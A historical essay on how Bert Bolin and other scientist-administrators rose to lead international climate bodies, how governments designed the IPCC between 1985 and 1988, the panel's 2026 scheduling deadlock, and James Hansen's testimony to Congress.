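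Bolin described his career in the 2001 interview and in a book published in 2007, but he is not the best witness to why others chose him. Letters and minutes from 1967 would be better evidence than his memories or his friends' tributes.

Weart is probably right about what set Bolin apart, even if he understates the importance of Bolin's scientific ability. A weak scientist could not have led a committee of this kind for long. But Charney, who had started the discussion, was at least as distinguished a scientist, and Bolin became chairman. Bolin's experience and his way with people may explain the choice, but his Swedish nationality may also have been a reason.

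### What Swedish neutrality added

An American chairman could have made it harder for Soviet scientists to take part in GARP. Sweden had stayed out of NATO when Denmark and Norway joined in 1949, so a Swede did not obviously belong to either side. Weart thinks Bolin's nationality helped him but mattered less than his character.

In practice Swedish meteorology was closely aligned with the United States. Sörlin and Paglia show that Rossby's institute received substantial American military money, which he took care to pass through civilian bodies such as the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. From 1947 to the mid-1950s, several American military staff were always at the institute. In 1949 Rossby proposed that the US Office of Naval Research pay him $4,800 a year to pick out talented young meteorologists for work in America and to send back seminar papers. Philip Thompson, an American officer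 who had directed the Princeton computer project, considered the institute a perfect "listening post". Sweden kept secret links with the United States throughout the Cold War, and public inquiries revealed their extent only in the 1990s.

Bolin was therefore a citizen of a neutral country with close contacts in the country that dominated the research. Neutrality would have helped him much less without those contacts. Switzerland and Austria were also neutral, but Rossby had not built an institute in either. Nor was neutrality essential for running international programmes, since Wexler, an American official, and Bugaev, a Soviet one, had organised the World Weather Watch together.

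Sweden also had a stake in pollution policy, because Swedish scientists had found in the 1960s that rain was becoming more acidic and that much of the sulphur came from abroad. At Bolin's suggestion, Sweden made acid rain its case study for the 1972 UN conference in Stockholm, and he led the group that wrote it. The idea met some scepticism. Rodhe, who helped write the study, says that Bolin's "factual and passionate defence" did a lot to convince the critics. In 1979 Western European countries adopted a convention to limit cross-border sulphur pollution, so Bolin had seen scientific evidence help produce a treaty well before the IPCC existed.

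### From weather to climate, 1974 to 1988

In the summer of 1974 Bolin organised and chaired a two-week conference near Stockholm on the physical basis of climate. Rodhe calls it the first major planning effort for global climate research. GARP had been mainly about weather, and the conference began the work that led to the World Climate Research Programme, which took over GARP's climate research around 1980. Although Bolin's main job was running the meeting, he also used his knowledge of chemistry to contribute a paper criticising existing models of the carbon cycle, which few meteorologists could have written.

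Bolin held no formal advisory post in the Swedish government until 1983. He sat on its scientific advisory board until 1986 and then advised the prime minister on science policy until 1988. In a tribute after Bolin's death, Pachauri, a later IPCC chairman, wrote that Bolin also advised the deputy prime minister from 1988 to 1991. These posts cannot explain Bolin's rise, because he had been leading international programmes since the 1960s, but they probably gave him practice in explaining science to ministers. He was also advising a member government during his first three years as IPCC chairman, which would probably have drawn complaints if he had been an adviser to the American president.

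In the same years, Bolin edited reviews for ICSU's committee on environmental problems, including the review that formed the basis for the Villach conclusions of 1985. He also chaired the working group that led ICSU to start the International Geosphere-Biosphere Programme (IGBP) in 1986. The programme brought biologists and geophysicists together.

| Appointment | Knowledge | Contacts | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
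| Head of the Stockholm institute, 1957 | Computer forecasting | Rossby's colleagues in Sweden and America | Daily forecasting work; editing *Tellus* |
| Chairman of GARP's organising committee, 1967 | Forecasting and the carbon cycle | Leading meteorologists, Keeling, the first European satellite planners | An institute, a journal, ICSU's atmospheric committee and the space organisation's science |
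| Chairman of the IPCC, 1988 | The carbon cycle, acid rain and climate impacts | Tolba at UNEP, Swedish ministers, scientists in several large programmes | GARP, the 1974 conference and the IGBP working group |

By 1967 Bolin already had most of the specialist knowledge he is known for. He broadened it considerably over the next twenty years, but his record and contacts grew much more. By 1988 many scientists knew as much about climate as he did, but probably very few had chaired as many international bodies.

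### Nine years in the IPCC chair

Bolin chaired the IPCC through its first two reports, in 1990 and 1995. Pearce's obituary *Bert Bolin* (2008) describes him as a modest, quiet man who worked hard to bring in researchers with different views, including outright sceptics. He would not let the panel define the "dangerous" climate change that governments had promised in 1992 to prevent, because he thought defining it was a political judgement. Many people criticised him for this.

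Bolin also expressed his own opinions. In 1991 he scolded politicians who used scientific disagreements about details as an excuse for delay, saying, "It is better to be roughly right now, rather than precisely right later." In 1997 he suggested that 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide might be a safe limit, when most people thought 550 would be low enough. Because he kept his own views out of the panel's findings, he could campaign a little without making governments distrust the reports.

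Bolin's best-known contribution as chairman was to suggest the word "discernible" to describe the human influence on climate. In 1995 government delegates in Madrid spent a day and a half arguing over the final sentences of the summary of the science. After midnight, when the official translators had gone home, Bolin proposed the word in place of "appreciable". The exhausted delegates applauded, and, according to Weart, the gavel came down before the Saudi delegate could object.

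Bolin had to know the science well enough to see that the authors could accept the word, but other scientists in the room knew it too. He had also spent thirty years watching committees get tired, and he seems to have known when this one was ready to agree.

### White, Houghton and Watson

Three other scientists rose similarly, by running institutions. Robert White's influence came at first from his posts at the Weather Bureau and NOAA, which let him trade commitments between Washington and the WMO. He also helped found the World Weather Watch.

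In 1979 White chaired the first World Climate Conference in Geneva. The organisers commissioned reviews of the science well in advance, and scientists discussed and revised them before the experts met to agree on conclusions. Many later meetings copied this method. The conference attracted little attention because its experts could agree only on a cautious statement of concern. White chaired it two years after leaving NOAA, which suggests that his standing no longer depended on his office.

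John Houghton, an Oxford physicist who designed satellite instruments for measuring the temperature of the atmosphere, ran the UK Met Office from 1983 to 1991. From 1981 to 1984 he chaired the scientific committee of the World Climate Research Programme, the successor to the GARP committee that Bolin had led. Bolin wrote a chapter for a book on the global climate that Houghton edited in 1984. When the IPCC began, Houghton became the first chairman of its working group on the science, and the Met Office provided staff to support the work.

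Houghton's group strongly influenced the 1990 report. About 170 scientists met in a dozen workshops during 1989, and the group then asked nearly every climate expert in the world for comments. Weart quotes a historian of the climate treaty who thought the report "seized the intellectual high ground from the moment it was published" and made it harder for the United States and others to use uncertainty as a reason for delay. The group had considerable influence on the agenda but much less on the outcome, since the Bush administration still kept binding limits on emissions out of the 1992 convention.

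Robert Watson owed his policy career mostly to his record of organising assessments. He was a British chemist who moved to the United States, managed NASA's research on the upper atmosphere and led international assessments of the ozone layer in the 1980s. The assessments gave governments a single statement of the evidence, so each country did not have to rely on its own experts. He joined President Clinton's science office in 1993 and moved to the World Bank in 1996. He also co-chaired the IPCC's working group on impacts for the 1995 report and succeeded Bolin as chairman of the panel in 1997. Watson's early expertise was in ozone chemistry, which is distinct from climate science but overlaps with it, and his main contribution to the IPCC was a way of getting hundreds of scientists to agree on a report.

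All four men had been working scientists before they became administrators, and all had experience dealing with governments. But they are also the ones who succeeded, so their careers make the route look more reliable than it was. Few people outside the field have heard of Bo Döös, though he also trained at Rossby's institute, ran it while Bolin was in Paris, and co-edited the review behind the Villach conclusions.

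### How Watson lost the chair

The IPCC's member governments elect its chairman. In April 2002, at a meeting in Geneva, they chose Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, over Watson by 76 votes to 49. Watson had just led the panel through its third report and had wanted to stay on.

The administration of George W. Bush supported Pachauri. In February 2001, a few weeks after Bush took office, a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil had asked the White House in a memo whether the United States could have Watson replaced. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, obtained the memo and published it shortly before the vote. Watson's years in the Clinton White House probably also counted against him with the new administration. Bolin had advised Swedish governments for years, and that work had not turned the United States against him.

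The memo proves that ExxonMobil wanted Watson out, but not that the company decided the result. The United States had only one vote, although it could influence others. Many developing countries had their own reasons to prefer Pachauri. Since the early 1990s they had objected to scientists from rich countries setting the terms of the debate. The IPCC had responded by giving each working group one co-chair from a developing country, but both chairmen of the full panel had been born in Europe. An Indian candidate with American support could attract governments that disagreed about almost everything else in climate policy.

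Watson's scientific reputation and his record of running assessments were as good in 2002 as they had been in 1997, but they were not enough to keep him as chairman of the IPCC. He needed the votes of governments, and some of those governments had changed. In 1990 the prestige of the IPCC's scientists had given them an effective veto over attempts to water down its summaries until they meant nothing, but they had no such veto over the choice of chairman.

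The panel's next report, published in 2007 under Pachauri, was firmer about the human role in warming than the one Watson had overseen, though ExxonMobil may have hoped that a new chairman would soften the findings. Pachauri accepted the IPCC's share of that year's Nobel Peace Prize. Watson became chief scientific adviser to the British environment ministry in the same year and later chaired the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity.

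## How the IPCC came to be set up, and who decided it

Governments could vote Watson out because they are the IPCC's members. In *Origin and Design*, a chapter on the panel's beginnings, Skodvin calls the choice to make them members both novel and risky, since no large scientific assessment had given governments such a role before. An obvious alternative already existed in a panel of six eminent scientists, including Bolin, that advised the UN agencies on greenhouse gases. Between 1985 and 1988, a fairly small number of officials passed over that panel and created one made up of governments.

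Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, reconstructs how the IPCC was set up. He had worked for the IPCC as an analyst and drew on the recollections of several people involved, but he admits that much of what happened inside the American government is "still shrouded in mystery".

### Villach, October 1985

The WMO, UNEP and ICSU held a series of climate meetings in the Austrian town of Villach. In 1980 the participants thought the science was too uncertain to start planning how to manage carbon dioxide. 89 people from 29 countries met there in October 1985. They had a review that Bolin's institute had been preparing since 1982, mostly with UNEP money. They agreed that in the first half of the 21st century the world could warm by more than it ever had in human history.

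The scientists also addressed policy in their statement. They warned that governments were planning dams, farms and coastal defences as if the future climate would resemble the past one, which was no longer a safe assumption. Energy policy, they added, could strongly affect how fast the world warmed. They asked the three sponsors to set up a small task force on greenhouse gases and, if necessary, to start considering a global convention.

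In *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, Franz (1997) found little difference between the Villach findings and those of earlier reports. The expected warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide was still 1.5 to 4.5°C, as in the Charney report, and Bolin's review projected a slightly slower rise in carbon dioxide than earlier studies had. Including other greenhouse gases brought the equivalent of a doubling forward to about 2030, but the academy's 1983 committee had already argued for paying attention to those gases.

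Franz therefore asks why the scientists drew bolder conclusions from similar facts. They attended as individuals, so they did not have to defend any government's policy. Tolba also urged them to encourage debate about a radical shift away from fossil fuels. Some were biologists and engineers who had not followed climate research closely and were startled by it. The chairman, James Bruce, ran Canada's weather service, and an official from Alberta had asked him whether the province was "throwing good money after bad" by bailing out farms hit by drought.

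The ozone agreement probably mattered too. In 1983 the academy's committee had listed ozone among several problems on which countries would need decades to make even modest progress, but in March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention to protect the ozone layer. Thomas Malone, an American scientist, had advised Congress in 1984 that climate change called for "caution not panic". At the Villach meeting he said that he had changed his mind and that it was time to start work on a climate convention.

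Franz's comparison of the reports is convincing, but her explanation of the scientists' motives is less certain because it relies partly on interviews from 1997, after Villach had become famous. In 1985 the press ignored the meeting, and the WMO and UNEP used its report mainly as an internal document. The report reached more readers in 1987 through the Brundtland Commission, a UN inquiry into environment and development. Gordon Goodman, a scientist who had been at Villach, advised the commission on energy. Several observers credit him with drafting its passages on climate, which came almost entirely from the Villach report.

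American officials noticed the report sooner, because some of them disliked it. Participants from the US Department of Energy thought the statement was too strong and complained loudly when they got home.

### Tolba's letter and the six advisers

Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, wanted a climate treaty and did not think governments needed another assessment. UNEP's long-range plan had called for a climate convention in 1985, and Tolba believed he could repeat his success with ozone. After Villach he began discussing a convention with the WMO and ICSU, and wrote to US Secretary of State George Shultz, urging the United States to act.

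The discussions with the WMO and ICSU quickly led to the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases (AGGG), set up in July 1986. The three organisations each nominated two of its six members: Bolin, Goodman, the Canadian climatologist Kenneth Hare, the Soviet physicist Georgy Golitsyn, the climate modeller Syukuro Manabe and the Egyptian botanist Mohamed Kassas.

The group's six members had outstanding credentials, but their sponsors gave them no budget and no definite list of questions to answer. The group did not have to report to national governments or even to the governing bodies of the WMO, UNEP and ICSU. One observer compared its members to private consultants to the heads of the three organisations. Bolin later told Agrawala that he had been "very ambivalent" about the group "because it had no money and no muscle".

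### The compromise in Washington

A board of officials from several American agencies discussed Tolba's letter to Shultz during 1986 and disagreed about almost everything. The Department of Energy argued against using the Villach report to justify a treaty, because government officials had not prepared it. Agrawala suspects some professional jealousy. The department had been running its own assessment, which competed with the Villach meetings for scientists, and its staff had tried to promote their work at Villach without much success.

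The White House considered the evidence inconclusive and did not want to pay for expensive policies based on it. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a convention but suggested that governments first take part in an international assessment to settle the disputed science.

The agencies compromised by recommending an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science of climate change. This gave the Department of Energy the official experts it wanted and let the White House put off a decision. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department could hope that governments that had taken part in an assessment would be more willing to negotiate.

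The Americans did not want Tolba to run the IPCC. He had annoyed some of their Latin American allies during the ozone talks, and according to Agrawala, people at the WMO also reportedly wanted to stop him from "capturing" the climate issue as he had captured ozone. The WMO was a natural sponsor but knew little about policy responses, so the Americans proposed that it share sponsorship with UNEP. ICSU dropped out because it was more interested in research than in policy and, as a non-governmental body, fitted awkwardly into an intergovernmental scheme.

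The United States was the UN system's largest funder, so it had influence at the WMO. In May 1987 the WMO's congress passed a vague resolution calling for "appropriate mechanisms" to study greenhouse gases further. About a week later, its Executive Council asked the WMO's secretary-general to work with Tolba on an intergovernmental mechanism to assess the size, timing and effects of climate change. Agrawala dates the council's resolution to early June and Skodvin dates it to May. UNEP's governing body welcomed the plan soon afterwards.

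Other governments had their own reasons to agree. Any serious response to climate change would affect energy and land use, and they had learned from the ozone talks that a scientific assessment could lead to a treaty. Peter Usher, who advised Tolba on ozone, said that "politics caught up with ozone", whereas "climate change was born in politics".

### Döös, Sundararaman and the first session

The resolution left the design of the mechanism open, and officials spent more than a year working it out, mostly in private. Some of the most useful ideas came from scientists who had become administrators.

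Bo Döös, Bolin's old colleague from Stockholm, worked on the question with Alan Hecht and others at the US National Climate Program Office. In the 1970s governments had formed an intergovernmental panel to oversee GARP's year of worldwide observations. Döös proposed a similar panel to assess climate change, with nearly the name the IPCC eventually received. Other agencies revised the proposal, adding that the panel should include countries from every region.

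The American government never formally submitted the draft proposal, partly because its own representative at the WMO opposed it. But WMO staff had been closely involved in the drafting, so they discussed it with UNEP and pursued it themselves. On 25 March 1988 the WMO's secretary-general, Godwin Obasi, wrote to ask member governments whether they wanted to be represented on an "Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change".

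N. Sundararaman, a US Federal Aviation Administration scientist on loan to the WMO, influenced what the panel would study. He had started his career on the Climate Impact Assessment Program, a large American assessment in the early 1970s that covered effects as well as physical science, and he thought the new panel should do the same.

A narrow report on the physics would have been quicker to write and easier to defend. Economists' estimates of damage and of the cost of policies were much less certain than physicists' estimates of warming, and some people feared that the weaker chapters would make the stronger ones less credible. Sundararaman helped to draft the WMO resolution of 1987, which mentions effects, and pressed his former colleagues in the American agencies to support a broad assessment. The WMO and UNEP added policy responses in the summer of 1988, when he was already the panel's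 secretary.

The IPCC first met in November 1988. Malta had just asked the UN General Assembly to have the panel also consider legal instruments and the contents of a possible convention, so Sundararaman's background papers discussed whether to form three working groups or five. In his opening speech, Tolba told the delegates to form three, on science, impacts and responses, and they agreed. Malta's legal questions went to the group on responses.

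The delegates elected Bolin chairman. Governments had already negotiated who would lead the working groups. Britain got the group on science, under Houghton, and the Soviet Union got the one on impacts, under the meteorologist Yuri Izrael. The United States took the one on responses and appointed Fred Bernthal, a State Department official, to lead it.

Döös and Sundararaman probably did more to shape the IPCC before it met than most members of the AGGG. They had worked inside earlier programmes and were now in the offices where people wrote the drafts. But neither man created the panel alone, and Agrawala says only that it bore "some resemblance" to Döös's proposal. Agrawala also seems to have learned of the idea's origins from Döös himself.

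### Why six eminent scientists lost the job

Nobody seems to have doubted that the AGGG's members knew their subject. But governments, which would have to design any climate policy and persuade their citizens to pay for it, had no say in the group's work, and most hardly knew what it was doing.

The AGGG was also very small. In his history for the American Institute of Physics, Weart quotes a policy expert who argued that a handful of people could not credibly speak for all the disciplines involved, each with its own competing schools of thought. The group had no money, so it relied on private foundations and on scientists who were already campaigning for action, which made some governments suspect that its advice was partisan.

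In the mid-1980s Stephen Schneider, the founding editor of *Climatic Change*, doubted that another assessment would be worth the scientists' time. Bolin answered that many countries, especially developing ones, "simply don't trust assessments" in which their own scientists and officials had played no part. With a budget, the AGGG could have hired more experts and published longer reports, but a minister in Brazil or India would still have had no particular reason to believe them.

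Agrawala also asks whether governments could have skipped the assessment and negotiated a treaty straight after Villach, as Tolba wanted. He thinks the science was strong enough. The evidence on climate in 1985 was at least as strong as the evidence on ozone at the time of the Vienna Convention, and probably stronger than the evidence on acid rain when European countries signed their convention in 1979. But influential governments had supported both of those treaties before negotiations began, and no such group supported a climate treaty in 1985. A climate treaty might also have forced countries to rebuild their energy industries, a much bigger change than the other two treaties required.

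This argument is plausible, but nobody can test it. Governments signed a convention with no binding limits in 1992, and a determined Tolba might have got a similar one a few years earlier, although the American agencies' reaction to his letter suggests he would have failed.

Governments could hardly have set up the IPCC much sooner. The WMO had formed expert panels on climate change in the 1970s, but Agrawala thinks the science was too sketchy then to interest policymakers. In his view, the first good opportunity came just after Villach, so the AGGG was probably avoidable with hindsight.

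Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, and critics have used this to dismiss the summaries as political documents. But involving governments also taught officials about climate change. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 convention, told Agrawala that the IPCC had educated many government bureaucrats about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate. The six-member AGGG, which last met in 1990, could not have done this, however good its reports were.

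### Bellagio, Toronto and the order of events

The AGGG gave some more outspoken scientists an official platform. Michael Oppenheimer, who ran the atmosphere programme at the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, joined Goodman and George Woodwell in planning two workshops under the AGGG's name. Goodman raised money from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund. About fifty experts met at Villach in the autumn of 1987, and a smaller group that included policy officials met at Bellagio in Italy that November.

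The Bellagio group suggested limiting global warming to 0.1°C per decade. The figure came mainly from estimates of how fast particular tree species could move to keep up with a changing climate. The group calculated that meeting this limit could require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by as much as two thirds. Agrawala objects that one limit could not sensibly apply to every ecosystem and society, and that scientists had no special authority to decide how much warming people should tolerate.

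Agrawala shows that a common account of the IPCC's origins is wrong about the decision to create it. Oppenheimer gave a version of this account in 1989, when he wrote that Bellagio had provided a basis for the recommendations of the Toronto conference of June 1988, which in turn had given impetus to the creation of the IPCC. The account seems plausible because the IPCC first met five months after Toronto.

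| Date | Steps towards the IPCC | Scientists' meetings and other events |
|---|---|---|
| October 1985 | | Villach conference |
| 1986 | American agencies discuss Tolba's letter | The AGGG begins work |
| May to June 1987 | WMO resolutions | |
| September to November 1987 | Officials work on the design | Villach and Bellagio workshops |
| March 1988 | The WMO invites governments to join | |
| June 1988 | | Toronto conference, during a heat wave in the United States |
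| November 1988 | First session | |

The WMO asked for an intergovernmental assessment five months before Bellagio and a year before Toronto. Toronto and the heat also came after Obasi's letter, so they cannot explain the proposal that governments received, although they may have increased interest in the panel once it existed. Bellagio is a little harder to rule out because it took place while officials were still designing the mechanism, and some of them may have paid attention to it. However, Agrawala finds no role for it in the decision.

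Oppenheimer's blog post *How the IPCC Got Started*, written after the IPCC shared the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize, gives an account much closer to Agrawala's. He now traces American support for the panel to Tolba's letter. He also says that William Nitze, a State Department official, wrote to him a few years after the events that his group's activities had played a significant part. In this account, one of the government's motives was to stop activist scientists from controlling the policy agenda.

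This fits the dates if American officials were worried by Villach, the AGGG and the plans for further meetings, rather than by the workshops, which had not yet taken place when the WMO passed its resolutions. If so, Oppenheimer and his colleagues would have helped to bring about the IPCC, partly by alarming people who disagreed with them. But the evidence is thin, because Nitze was crediting the person he was writing to, and Oppenheimer summarises the letter without quoting it.

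### What Toronto asked for

The Toronto conference had much more effect on public attention than on the creation of the IPCC. By the time it opened, the heat wave had sent so many journalists looking for a climate story that the organisers had to add press rooms.

By Franz's count, only 73 of the 341 delegates were physical scientists, although Weart calls the meeting "dominated by scientist experts". The others were 138 politicians, ambassadors, advisers and senior officials, 50 people from industry and energy, 50 environmental activists and 30 social scientists. The delegates came from 46 countries, and most had no authority to commit their governments.

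The conference's target was a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions from the 1988 level by 2005. Participants later disagreed about where it had come from. Some credited the working group on energy, led by the Brazilian physicist José Goldemberg, which had calculated that better efficiency could cut emissions by 10% and cleaner energy sources by another 10%. Others said that environmental campaigners had pushed the target through, or that it was a compromise between the much larger cut discussed at Bellagio and the wish of some countries to do almost nothing. Franz thinks it probably came from both the energy group's work and the campaigners' pressure.

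Toronto's 20% target was not a scientific estimate of what would be safe. The Bellagio calculations implied a cut up to three times as large, and nobody at Toronto claimed to have shown that 20% would keep warming within the Bellagio limit.

The delegates had asked for a 20% cut in emissions from 1988 levels by 2005. Emissions instead rose by more than 33%, which left them at least two thirds higher than the target. Even so, campaigners kept using the 20% figure as a benchmark for years.

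### Did the Americans want the IPCC to fail?

Weart calls the Reagan administration the IPCC's "principal architect" and believes that the panel's rules were intended to be "a recipe for paralysis". At the first meeting, he writes, American lobbyists linked to the fossil fuel industry advised delegates from oil-producing countries such as Saudi Arabia. The panel could publish a report only if every participating government agreed to the wording, so a single hostile government could, in principle, block it. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority.

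Agrawala describes a compromise between agencies with different aims. He agrees that the White House saw a chance to delay. But officials at the Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department supported the same plan because they thought it would help bring about a treaty, and they would have had no reason to design a panel that could never report.

The two historians disagree less than it first appears. Weart also describes the split in Washington, and says conservatives in the administration accepted a new panel because they were more afraid of what the AGGG's independent scientists might say. Nitze's letter, as Oppenheimer reports it, supports this account. Skodvin thinks the United States probably wanted more control over any discussion of government action, and it gained some by chairing the working group on responses. The American chairman reportedly used the position to argue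 that existing US policies were working and that nothing more was urgent.

Agrawala's explanation of the decision to create the panel is still the better one. The agencies settled on an intergovernmental assessment in 1986 or early 1987, whereas the rule of unanimity that Weart describes came from a meeting in late 1988. Some people at that meeting may well have hoped to paralyze the panel, but that can't explain why the Environmental Protection Agency had supported an intergovernmental assessment two years earlier. Nor had anyone planned the panel in much detail, and the delegates did not discuss how outside experts would review the reports until 1989.

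If some officials expected the IPCC to get stuck, they misjudged the delegates. Weart points out that nearly all of them were scientists, even those from small countries, which often sent someone from the weather service. Scientists expect anyone who objects to give a credible reason. Oppenheimer suspects that the US administration expected most scientists to take years to reach any conclusion and then to express it badly. He calls American support for the panel "a miscalculation", because its first report came less than two years after its first session and prepared the way for the 1992 convention.

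### The panel in 2026

The IPCC's 195 member governments have been unable since 2024 to agree on a timetable for its seventh assessment. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa was their sixth failure in a row. The chairman, Jim Skea, suspended the meeting without a decision on the timetable or the budget. One of the panel's co-chairs says in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) that governments used to approve such timetables in a few minutes.

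The scientists who lead the working groups have proposed finishing all three main reports by September 2028, in time for November, when governments are due to review their progress under the 2015 Paris Agreement. But Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and five other countries want the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions to appear in 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse*. They say a faster schedule would put too much pressure on reviewers and make the reports less rigorous and inclusive.

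Some scientists and governments suspect that oil producers are stalling. Some may be, but Kenya has also asked for more time. Its representative, the climate scientist Joyce Kimutai, says that a very fast process would exclude people from poorer countries. Bolin made a similar argument in the 1980s for involving governments. Other poor countries oppose a delay. After the Addis Ababa session, the group of least developed countries said that delay could keep the latest science out of the 2028 review, as Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* reports.

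Nearly forty years later, what Weart called a recipe for paralysis has had some effect on the dates of the reports, though not on their findings. The authors are still working. Skea told delegates that the panel's "engine room" was healthy, but warned that current contributions of 3.5 million Swiss francs might not be enough to complete the assessment. He said the panel would need more than 5.8 million a year without sharp spending cuts.

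Part of the shortage comes from the United States, which first proposed the IPCC and was its largest funder, giving an average of $1.7 million a year under President Biden. US envoys stayed away from a session in China in early 2025, and that year the Trump administration told federal employees not to work on the next report. Pulver reports in *Trump withdraws US from 66 international organizations and treaties* that in January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to leave the IPCC, the 1992 climate convention and 64 other bodies and agreements. For UN bodies, the order defines withdrawal as ending participation and funding as far as the law allows.

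In *Leaving the IPCC and UNFCCC is Bad for the United States*, Pielke argues that the administration has acted against its own interests, because the United States helped create the panel as a check on climate activism. Checking activism was one of the motives in 1986, though the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency had others.

American scientists can still take part through the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, which is hosted by the American Geophysical Union (AGU), a scientific society. The alliance handles nominations of experts for the seventh assessment, according to AGU's *Call for Experts for Upcoming IPCC Work*. Like the scientists at Villach in 1985, those chosen will contribute without representing their government.

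## James Hansen and the scientists who testified to Congress

Bolin and Houghton gained much of their influence by running committees. James Hansen, who ran NASA's small Goddard Institute, avoided large committees when he could and reached politicians through newspapers and congressional hearings. He testified to Congress less than a year after publishing a paper in *Science*, but then testified on and off for six years before many people noticed.

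### From Venus to the front page

Hansen grew up in Iowa, one of seven children of a tenant farmer, and wrote his doctoral thesis on the atmosphere of Venus. Ichtiaque Rasool, an atmospheric scientist, got him his job at the Goddard Institute. NASA later accepted an experiment he had proposed for a mission to Venus, but he gave up his place on the project to build a computer model of the Earth's climate. In Lipsky's *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, the source notes to a book on climate politics, Hansen explains that other planets are interesting, but "if our own planet is changing, that's even more interesting."

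Around 1977, Hansen also began combining weather-station records into a temperature curve for the whole planet. The best earlier curve covered only the Northern Hemisphere. In Weart's *Interview of James Hansen* (2000), Hansen says his group found that stations as much as 1,000 km apart tended to warm and cool together, so one station could represent a wide area. This let the group estimate temperatures in the Southern Hemisphere and gave Hansen a global record he could extend every year.

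Hansen and his co-authors spent about two years getting their paper on carbon dioxide into print. *Science* sent it back twice and *Nature* once, mainly because it was three or four times too long, and Hansen cut it by only 10 or 15% each time. The final version compared the temperature record with a simple climate model and projected warming of "almost unprecedented magnitude" over the next century. Hansen also mentioned that the Northwest Passage might open, partly to get people's attention.

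Shortly before *Science* published the paper on 28 August 1981, Hansen sent a copy to Walter Sullivan, a New York Times science reporter he had met over lunch. Sullivan's story made the front page on 22 August, and both the Times and the Washington Post discussed the paper in editorials. Hansen had contacted Sullivan on his own initiative, although he knew that publicity could hurt a scientist. As a young researcher, he had met the astronomer Carl Sagan just after Harvard refused Sagan tenure, and he assumed that Sagan's popular work was part of the reason.

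### A lost grant and a first hearing

A NASA grant had paid for Hansen's research. When NASA indicated that it would not renew the grant, David Slade of the Department of Energy said his department would take over the funding, but Fred Koomanoff then replaced Slade. The department held a workshop that seemed to Hansen mainly an attempt to dispute his paper, and the programme's chief scientist, Michael MacCracken, criticised the paper in a letter to *Science*. Hansen went to see Koomanoff but received no funding.

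Hansen thinks the publicity lost him the grant. He may be right, but the Reagan administration was ending most of the department's carbon dioxide programme at the time, so he might have lost it even if the paper had drawn less attention. Rasool, who had helped Hansen get his job, later published an attack accusing Hansen and his co-authors of trying to increase their own funding.

Around this time Rafe Pomerance came to New York to talk to Hansen. Pomerance, who died in May 2026, was an environmental campaigner who had been trying since the late 1970s to interest policymakers in carbon dioxide. In later years, Hansen dealt with him more often than with members of Congress. Pomerance may have arranged Hansen's first invitation to testify, but Hansen isn't sure and thinks he was invited because his work had been in the newspapers.

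The organisers of the hearing, held in early 1982, wanted to stop the Department of Energy from ending its climate research. Hansen showed three graphs. One came from the *Science* paper. Another showed that the sea had risen 12 to 15 cm in a century, including a few centimetres caused by water expanding as it warmed. The last showed that other trace gases had together added as much to the greenhouse effect in the previous decade as carbon dioxide had.

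Hansen told a committee aide that he was about to lose his funding. The aide offered to forward his proposal to the department and indicate that the committee was interested. Hansen declined because he thought money won through politics would not last.

### The hearings of 1986 and 1987

By the time Hansen testified to the Senate in June 1986, his group had a much better model. The old one represented the atmosphere as a single column of air, while the new one simulated the whole globe in three dimensions and was harder to explain. Senator John Chafee's subcommittee was considering the ozone layer as well as the climate. In *Accommodating Climate Change Science*, Besel (2013) describes how Hansen lost his audience by talking about which gases went into the model and which of its details were unreliable. Chafee told him to slow down and had to ask what the green areas on a map meant. When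 Chafee asked what he would do if he were king, Hansen called himself a "befuddled scientist" and said he wanted to understand the problem better first.

Other witnesses were blunter. In January 1987 the geochemist Wallace Broecker told senators that he had come "as sort of the prophet" and that harsh changes were coming whatever laws they passed. In October *Time* put global warming on its cover, so editors were at least aware of the subject when Hansen testified to the Senate's energy committee in November.

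Timothy Wirth, a Colorado Democrat, chaired that hearing. He had become involved with climate change through his friendship with Sagan and early data from friends and neighbours who worked at NOAA, according to Colorado Public Radio's *30 Years Later, Tim Wirth Is Still Fighting The Climate Change Battle*. Hansen presented scenario A, in which greenhouse gases kept growing at the usual rates, and scenario B, in which they grew more slowly. He considered B more plausible. The senators asked him nothing about the model. Besel reports that Clarence Brown, the deputy secretary of commerce, said no one had confirmed any direct climate change from carbon dioxide.

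| | November 1987 | 23 June 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Weather in Washington | Rain | Close to 100°F, during a national drought |
| Hansen's main claim | Greenhouse gases would warm the planet, probably somewhere between scenarios A and B | The warming had begun, and the greenhouse effect was very probably the cause |
| Evidence | Results from the three-dimensional model, including maps of future temperatures | The same maps, a paper that a journal had accepted, and record warmth in the first five months of 1988 |
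| How he began | With a description of his simulations | With three conclusions |
| Coverage | Nothing in the New York Times or the Washington Post | The front page of the New York Times, national television and newspapers abroad |

Hansen told Weart that he did not think his 1988 message was very different from his earlier testimony, only a little clearer. The evidence had changed more between 1981 and 1988, when his group built the new model and global temperatures rose by another 0.2°C.

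### 23 June 1988

Hansen (2021) recalls in *1988*, a draft chapter of his memoirs, that he telephoned Pomerance the day before the hearing to make sure reporters would come. "I'm going to make a pretty strong statement," he said. NASA and the White House budget office had already cleared his written testimony with few changes. He then wrote his spoken version by hand on the plane and in a hotel room.

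Hansen finished his testimony the next morning during a meeting at NASA headquarters. Rasool, by then chief scientist of NASA's Earth science programme, said there that "no respectable scientist" would claim to have detected human-made warming. Hansen replied that he knew a scientist, respectable or not, who was about to make that claim.

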